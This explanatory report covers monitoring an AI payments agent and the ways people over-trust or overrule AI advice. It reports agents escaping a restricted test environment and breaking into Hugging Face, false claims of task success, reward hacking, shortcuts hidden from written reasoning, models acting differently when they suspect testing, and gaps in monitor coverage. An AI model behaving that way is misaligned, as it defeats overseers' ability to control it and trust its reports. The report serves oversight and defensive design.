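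Hard limits cannot stop the desk's most likely failure, the release of a fraudulent payment, because the agent is allowed to release payments. Agents can also get past the limits. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI research model escaped their restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on such environments alone, and says that OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

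### Comparison with a baseline

A behavioural baseline describes how the agent normally works. The bank builds it from a few weeks in which people checked the agent's work. For each case in that period, it records which tools the agent used, how many searches it made, how long it took and whether it escalated. The bank then charts these figures daily, as it does with the firing rates of rules.

Suppose the agent normally checks the receiving account before 98% of its 440 daily releases. On a control chart of that share, the lower three-sigma limit is 96%. If the share falls to 93%, the chart will almost certainly signal on the first day. The number of escalations might barely change, because most of the unchecked payments are genuine.

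*Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) distinguishes normal behaviour from intended behaviour. A baseline can describe only normal behaviour, because it is built from past cases. If the agent has never checked accounts held at the bank itself, skipping that check is normal, and comparing new cases with old ones will not flag it. Onnes therefore argues that people have to specify separately what the system ought to do. For the desk, they could write a short list of requirements that software can test on every case, such as "check the age of every receiving account before release".

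After the bank changes models, it has to rebuild the baseline from checked work, or any fault in the new agent will count as normal.

### A second model as reviewer

Some questions are too open for a chart or a checklist, such as whether a search had anything to do with the payment. A second model can review the whole sequence:

1. The bank gives the reviewer the original task and limits, in the bank's own words.
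2. It adds the log of every action and every result, taken from the tools' records, not from the agent's summary.
3. It asks the reviewer to check each step against the task and name any step that breaks a requirement.
4. It converts the answer into a score and sends cases above a threshold to a person.
5. It measures the reviewer on cases that people have already labelled, including plenty of sound ones.

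The second and third steps make a large difference, as Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed with a simulated support desk. He took correct runs and inserted a single fault into each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of them. But its input was identical to the input from the correct run, so it must have flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, exposes this:

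paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

The answer was zero for that judge. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi found no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%. At that rate, the agent's 440 releases a day would produce about 16 false alarms. He also inserted the faults himself in a scripted setting, and real faults are probably harder to find.

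Other tests have gone less well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had models judge 292 runs by web-browsing agents that experts had labelled. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of faults a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right. The language-model judges scored 84% to 90% at spotting agents that repeated themselves, but only 27% to 34% for unintended side effects. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the second range is imprecise. The gap still makes sense, because repetition is visible in the log, while a side effect may be a change to something the log doesn't record.

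Judges also did poorly at identifying the false claims of success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the customer-service tasks, no pairing of the five judges with the five sets of instructions exceeded 0.65. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on, and ran 3,300 times faster. For the same amount of human review, it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

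The classifier presumably learned how these agents phrase a false claim, so a bank would have to retrain it when the agent's style changed. The paper recommends using such classifiers to choose cases for review, and checking the records when more is at stake. The payments desk can easily check its records, so it needs neither kind of model to establish whether a payment is on hold.

### Written reasoning

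Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A reviewer who reads it might find that the agent plans to skip a search, which the final file would not show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether open-weight models acknowledged the influence of misleading hints. When a model acknowledged the influence in its reasoning, its answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, the model mentioned the influence in neither its reasoning nor its answer.

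Reasoning can be useful for monitoring without being a complete account of how the model reached its decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually reached its answer, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. If a harmful plan is too complicated to carry out without writing it down, it will appear in the reasoning, even if the reasoning leaves out much else. A payments agent can skip a search without such a plan, so its reasoning may not show that it did.

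Whether reading the reasoning helps also depends on the models. AISI found that monitors of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were significantly less reliable when they read only its actions than when they read its reasoning, according to Forkast. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in much smaller models. But AISI later found the reverse when GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules in a security simulation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

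OpenAI has not published the number of records in that comparison or an explanation for the result. The reasoning may have given the reviewer a plausible excuse for each action. A bank could guard against this by having the reviewer judge the actions before reading the reasoning, and by testing both arrangements on its own labelled cases.

The value of written reasoning may also be falling. In March 2026, the evidence suggested that models could hardly control what they wrote in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 0.3% of cases at a length of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases on shorter passages, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how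 it ‘thinks’*. The three September figures come from the same test, but the March figure is not directly comparable because control is harder over longer passages. A model that can shape its reasoning on request is not necessarily hiding anything, but a reviewer has less reason to assume that the text is a spontaneous record.

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence through training. A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. If mentioned shortcuts fell from 100 to 40 in every 1,000 tasks while unmentioned ones rose from 10 to 40, counting only the mentions would show a 60% drop when shortcuts had fallen by only 27%. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a monitor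 that looks for reward hacking in its training data, and that the company says it does not train its models against that monitor.

A bank that trains its own agent can penalise it for skipping a search, which the bank can verify from the log, but should use the agent's reasoning only to find cases worth investigating.

### Do models share blind spots?

A model that reviews another model may make the same mistakes. If both learned from similar data, the reviewer may accept an empty search result as a clean record for the same reason the agent did. AISI raises this risk for models from the same family, and its result with the two Astra models is consistent with it. When two models may share mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In an extreme case, two reviewers that approve everything would agree 100% of the time without catching any errors.

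One option is to use a reviewer from another developer. AISI evidently considers this worthwhile, because when OpenAI temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective. According to Diario TI, Anthropic monitors its models with weaker ones. This saves money, but a weaker model from the same developer may still share some of the monitored model's blind spots, and may fail to follow more complicated work.

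Another reply is that the evidence a reviewer has can matter more than where the reviewer comes from. With the same model but different evidence, Mohammadi's judge went from detecting no faults to detecting every fault of four types. A reviewer that can query the payment system directly doesn't have to rely on the agent's interpretation of an empty result.

The bank can also use monitors that are not language models, such as hard limits, word-frequency classifiers and activation probes. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the signals inside a model as it runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Probes need access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its agent usually does not have.

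A second model's approval therefore can't be treated as independent confirmation, but the second model can still be useful. The bank can measure how much the two models' blind spots overlap by having people label a random sample of cases, then counting the agent's errors that the second model also missed. AISI tested its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss some cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

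### Fixed test tasks

Monitoring live work shows a fault only after the agent has started making it. To catch some faults earlier, the bank can rerun a fixed set of test payments, as it does for its rules, whenever it or its supplier changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the memory. The set should include ordinary payments, rare ones and every past failure. The bank runs each payment several times on both the old and new versions, compares their results for each payment, and holds back the new version if it does worse on anything important.

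The repetitions matter because average accuracy can hide inconsistency. Suppose two agents each take ten test payments five times and are right in 80% of runs. Agent A is always right on eight payments and always wrong on two. Agent B is right four times out of five on every payment. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with outcome consistency:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

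Here p is the share of runs of one task that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1, while agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The bank can send the analyst the two kinds of payment that agent A gets wrong, but it can't do this for agent B, which could be wrong about any payment.

Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures that Rabanser and colleagues group under four headings.

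| Heading | Measures | How the bank could obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run the same payment five times and compare |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Introduce each change and divide the new accuracy by the old, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is and compare its answers with the results |
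| Safety | Compliance, severity of violations | Record how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how much harm each violation does |

The predictability measures are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The desk's agent is right 93.6% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 93.6% confidence in every decision, but identical confidence levels would not help the bank choose which decisions to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

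Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Accuracy rose much more over that period than reliability, which improved only slightly. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks. Recent models broke fewer constraints, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

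The study used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so a bank should copy the method and not rely on the scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. If an agent did the worst possible harm in 1% of runs, its safety score would still be 0.99, and averaging that with other scores would hide the harm further. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot.

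Passing every test does not prove that an agent is safe, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges. The bank would need about 370 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, using the method that gives Mohammadi's 3.6%. The agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Exame reports that six models in an OpenAI study wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

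Replaying real work reduces this problem. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. The payments desk could replay last month's referrals in the same way.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a larger bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 are harmful. If its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9 correct ones.

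| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,991 |
| All actions | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

At 20 minutes per alarm and six productive hours a day, the bank would need 56 people to find nine harmful actions. The reviewers would probably stop looking closely long before the end of the queue. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more harmful action, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false alarms.

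A cheaper solution is to add a second, more careful monitor that checks only the first one's alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, people receive 58 alarms a day, eight of them real. These figures assume that the second monitor is no worse on cases the first got wrong than on other cases, which is optimistic if the two are similar models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers. The first uses activation probes tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In the second, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. In the third, an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. The fourth, used for sensitive work, compares the agent's log with network records.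 Some of the most sensitive traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model.

OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of what the probes do not flag. Such a sample is the only way to learn what the first layer misses. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day, so a 5% sample would include a missed action about every 20 days, and a 0.2% sample about every 500 days. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents occurred in internal traffic that it reviewed only by sampling at 0.2%.

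A detection rate also covers only the actions that reach the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July 2026 may have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults found in their review. If the larger bank's monitor had the same gap, it would catch 81% of harmful actions instead of 90%. The Hugging Face incident began in tests where OpenAI had no such monitors running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

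### Setting the threshold

The bank can raise or lower the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but wastes more time. The right level depends on the factors that Partnership on AI uses to rank the need for monitoring. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

Stakes and reversibility can go directly into the threshold. A review is worth its cost when the expected loss it prevents is larger. If c is the cost of a review, L the loss from a harmful action and u the share of that loss that nobody could undo afterwards, the bank should review any action whose probability of harm exceeds:

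p = c / (L × u)

Suppose a review costs £10, including the inconvenience of the delay.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Share nobody can undo | Review if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release £2,400 to another bank | £2,400 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Release £2,400 to an account the bank can freeze | £2,400 | 25% | 1.7% |
| Release £240 to another bank | £240 | 100% | 4.2% |
| Add a note to a file | £20 | 10% | Never |

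Six of the 440 payments that the desk's agent releases (1.4%) are fraudulent. At that average rate, a person should check every release to another bank above about £730, unless the monitor can pick out a group with much lower risk. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises a harmful action. If she recognised only half, the thresholds would double.

How easily an action can be reversed also determines when it has to be checked. An unusual series of searches can be reviewed at the end of the day, but a payment to another bank must be checked before the money is sent. Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before an action, during execution and across several steps, but warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent.

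Fast detection is not enough for such payments. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, they alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has validated it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a real case in September 2026, in which the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Detection in 15 or 30 minutes would be good for a break-in that takes hours, but a fraudster can move a payment on to another account in 15 minutes.

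Someone also has to be available to respond to alarms. According to Diario TI, as of late October 2026 OpenAI's alerts reached people only during working hours, except in its most advanced training runs. A bank whose agent releases payments on a Sunday night needs a person on duty then, or software that holds the flagged payments until Monday.

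## How people accept wrong answers and overrule right ones

When an agent escalates a payment or a monitor raises an alarm, a person must decide whether the machine is right, and can make a mistake by accepting a wrong output or overruling a right one. Suppose the payments desk's agent recommends blocking all 60 payments it escalates. On an ordinary day, the analyst's decisions look like this.

| | Recommendation is right (34 frauds) | Recommendation is wrong (26 genuine payments) |
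|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts it and blocks | 31 | 2 |
| Analyst overrules it and releases | 3 | 24 |

The analyst makes five errors, wrongly accepting two recommendations and wrongly overruling three. If the manager thinks she overrules the agent too often and presses her to trust it, she might overrule it 15 times instead of 27. Even if only one of those overrides released a fraud, she would block 12 genuine payments and make 13 errors in all. If the manager instead urges her to be more suspicious of the agent, she might overrule it 35 times, releasing all 26 genuine payments but also nine frauds. The first change reduces wrong overrides and the second eliminates wrong acceptances, so a bank that counts only one kind of error could mistake a rise in total errors for an improvement.

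### Automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the analyst blocks a genuine payment because the agent recommended blocking it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the analyst might miss that the customer's phone number changed that morning because the agent's file did not mention it.

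The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and give less of it to work that a machine appears to be handling. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this account to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medical and military studies. It adds that language models worsen the problem because their fluent explanations make answers seem more credible.

Teaching people about AI is not enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers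 gave one group error-free recommendations and inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some wrong advice.

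These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the wrong advice did harm only in the cases where it appeared, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing out on good advice, rather than from wrong advice making its members decide worse than they would have alone.

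Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with an AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

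Some of this may come from a general tendency to follow advice. In another experiment described there, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. The bank should therefore not expect the analyst to be more careful just because the file is labelled as written by an AI.

How much people rely on AI also depends on how hard its answers are to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, and other research in which explanations reduced this overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A long argument for blocking a payment may therefore do more harm than good, while a link to the receiving account's opening date lets the analyst check the main claim in seconds.

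### Approval fatigue

Agents ask for permission much more often than older systems did. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Mitchell and colleagues describe inattention among users of agents, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

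The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users' approval would offer little protection unless they were several times more careful.

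Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users paid more attention to larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Plans may be more likely than single commands to need changes, but they also give the user more to judge. The payments desk's agent should therefore not ask the analyst to approve every search. Software can enforce limits on searches, leaving her to decide what happens to the payment.

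### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that people's skills fade when a machine does the work. If this happens to the analyst, she becomes less able to recognise the agent's mistakes and to take over from it when it fails.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after such a system came into routine use. They measured the share of examinations done without AI in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, this share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

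The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no comparable loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

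| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't rule it out.

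Differences between the studies might explain their results. The Norwegian doctors had agreed to take part, which may have kept them alert, while the Polish study used existing records. A drop in unaided performance can also come from lower effort rather than lost ability. Given the uncertainty, a bank could have the analyst decide some cases each week without the agent's file. This would keep her in practice and give the bank its own before-and-after comparison.

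### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, and it can persist even when people have good evidence that the machine is more accurate than a person. The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues that named it, cited in *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In other research, people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human expert with the same error rate.

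Lack of control is one reason people are reluctant to use algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for this control.

An analyst may override the agent for reasons other than aversion. She may have private information, such as something the customer told her on the phone that the agent doesn't know. She may worry about who will take the blame, or misjudge how reliable she and the agent are. To find out whether overrides help, researchers have to look at how the decisions turned out.

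### Judges who overrule risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, then recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 18% of the recommendations: 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

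A simple comparison of results would be misleading. A judge who detains more people will have less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores and 14 had committed misconduct, the rate would have been 17.5%. The 2.5-point difference measures the harm from the judge's choice of whom to release.

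Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. If a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers could see how that whole group behaved. Where no judge was that lenient, they extrapolated from the trend between stricter and more lenient judges.

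On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. These are estimates for the group, because the results for individual judges were too imprecise to tell reliably which ones were good.

The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so counting overrides would not distinguish them. Private information seems to explain why the better judges did better. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious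 violent crime while on release.

The analyst at the payments desk could make the same mistake. After one painful fraud involving a builder, she might block the next few genuine payments to builders. Her memory of the fraud is little help in judging the payment in front of her, even though it feels like private information.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that had begun to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could still hire whomever they wanted. An exception meant hiring an applicant while passing over one with a better rating.

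Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with job tenure falling 6% to 7% for each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, more exceptions should have led to longer stays.

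Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that the managers had chosen people who left sooner but worked better. The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because the green applicants turned the job down. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely.

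They also compared people who had applied to the same manager at the same time. Green applicants whom the manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. This is closer to a direct test of the exceptions, although it covers only applicants who were still available later.

### Accountability pressure

A recommendation can also change who gets the blame. If the analyst releases a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, she will have to explain her decision if the agent advised against it, but if she followed the agent's advice, she can say that the agent recommended it.

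Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges during a period when only some cases came with a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. If so, a person may follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it.

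Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily correct this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. However, earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that accountability reduced automation bias.

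These results are compatible if people try to avoid the mistakes others will blame them for. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a harmless one who stays in jail. If the bank disciplines the analyst for every fraud she releases but never for a genuine payment she blocks, she will probably accept too many recommendations to block.

### Misjudged confidence

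A person may use an AI's answer badly even when nobody is assigning blame. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure or when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. They reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that a disease was absent. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

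Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes explained these results best. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although both were reading the same X-ray. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a person combines the evidence like this:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Here b is the weight the person gives the AI. The correct weight is 1, provided the strength includes only what the AI adds to what the person already knows.

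Suppose the analyst sees that the receiving account is nine days old and puts the odds of fraud at 3 to 1, or 75%. The agent then recommends blocking the payment, which it is four times as likely to do for a fraudulent payment as for a genuine one. If the agent based its recommendation only on the account's age, the recommendation gives the analyst no new evidence, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

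| How the analyst treats the recommendation | Calculation | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it repeats her own evidence | 3 × 1 = 3 | 75% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight (b = 1) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 92% |
| Treats it as independent, with half weight (b = ½) | 3 × √4 = 6 | 86% |

In the last row, she gives the agent too little weight and still ends up too confident in its answer. Telling her to trust the agent more would make her overconfidence worse. Listing in the file the evidence that produced the recommendation would help, because she could then tell what was new.

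The AI in this experiment was an X-ray model from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. The mistakes were in how people combined evidence, and a better AI would not necessarily prevent them.

### Overrides that were right

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which people did notice a machine's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls about possible child neglect or abuse from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. They needed a supervisor's approval to leave a call uninvestigated if it scored 18 or more for the risk that a child would be removed from home.

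After staff began using the tool, the county discovered that a fault was giving it some wrong inputs, often zeros. Researchers could calculate the correct scores and compare them with the ones staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

These workers could notice when a score did not fit because, unlike the radiologists with the mammograms, they had information from a separate source. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records. The analyst is in a similar position if she phones the customer, but not if she only reads the agent's file.

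The study is good evidence that people can catch errors in real work, but weaker evidence about large errors, because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The comparison also uses the recalculated score as the standard, and a correct risk score does not show whether a family needed an investigation.

People may also be right to dismiss most of a machine's advice. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 medication alerts from a South Korean emergency department in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, but only 28 (7.3%) were appropriate for the patient, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses to be right.

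| | Doctor responded appropriately | Doctor responded inappropriately | Reviewers could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was inappropriate | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The first row is less reassuring, because doctors ignored 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. Overriding was usually right, but doctors may have made a habit of it and overridden useful alerts too. These percentages do not apply to alerts in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about the doctors' responses.

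The override rate also depends on the definition of an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used computer logs from the same hospital and found a rate of 63.8% across 102,887 alerts. Park and colleagues also counted cases in which a doctor cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. This broader definition and their choice of alerts both raised their rate.

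### Do people and AI decide better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments on how people and AI perform together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. This pattern matters more as AI improves, because the AI is stronger on more tasks. The average is now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments used older systems.

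Microsoft's diagnostic study of October 2026 found a large gap in accuracy between its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

This study compared the system with physicians but did not ask them to accept or reject its diagnoses, so it does not test overrides. A physician who would have reached the wrong diagnosis alone might still recognise an absurd one from the system. But if physicians overruled such a system at random on the very hard cases, 83% of their overrides would replace a correct diagnosis.

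In a yes-or-no decision, overrides help only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules. The analyst's overrides help, because 24 of the 27 are right. Suppose a better agent made only three wrong recommendations in 60. If she corrected all three but also overruled four correct ones, her overrides would raise the number of errors from three to four.

Anthropic's experiment allows a similar calculation for a newer system. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers blocked 143. Only six of those 143 had got past the automated check, so requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands.

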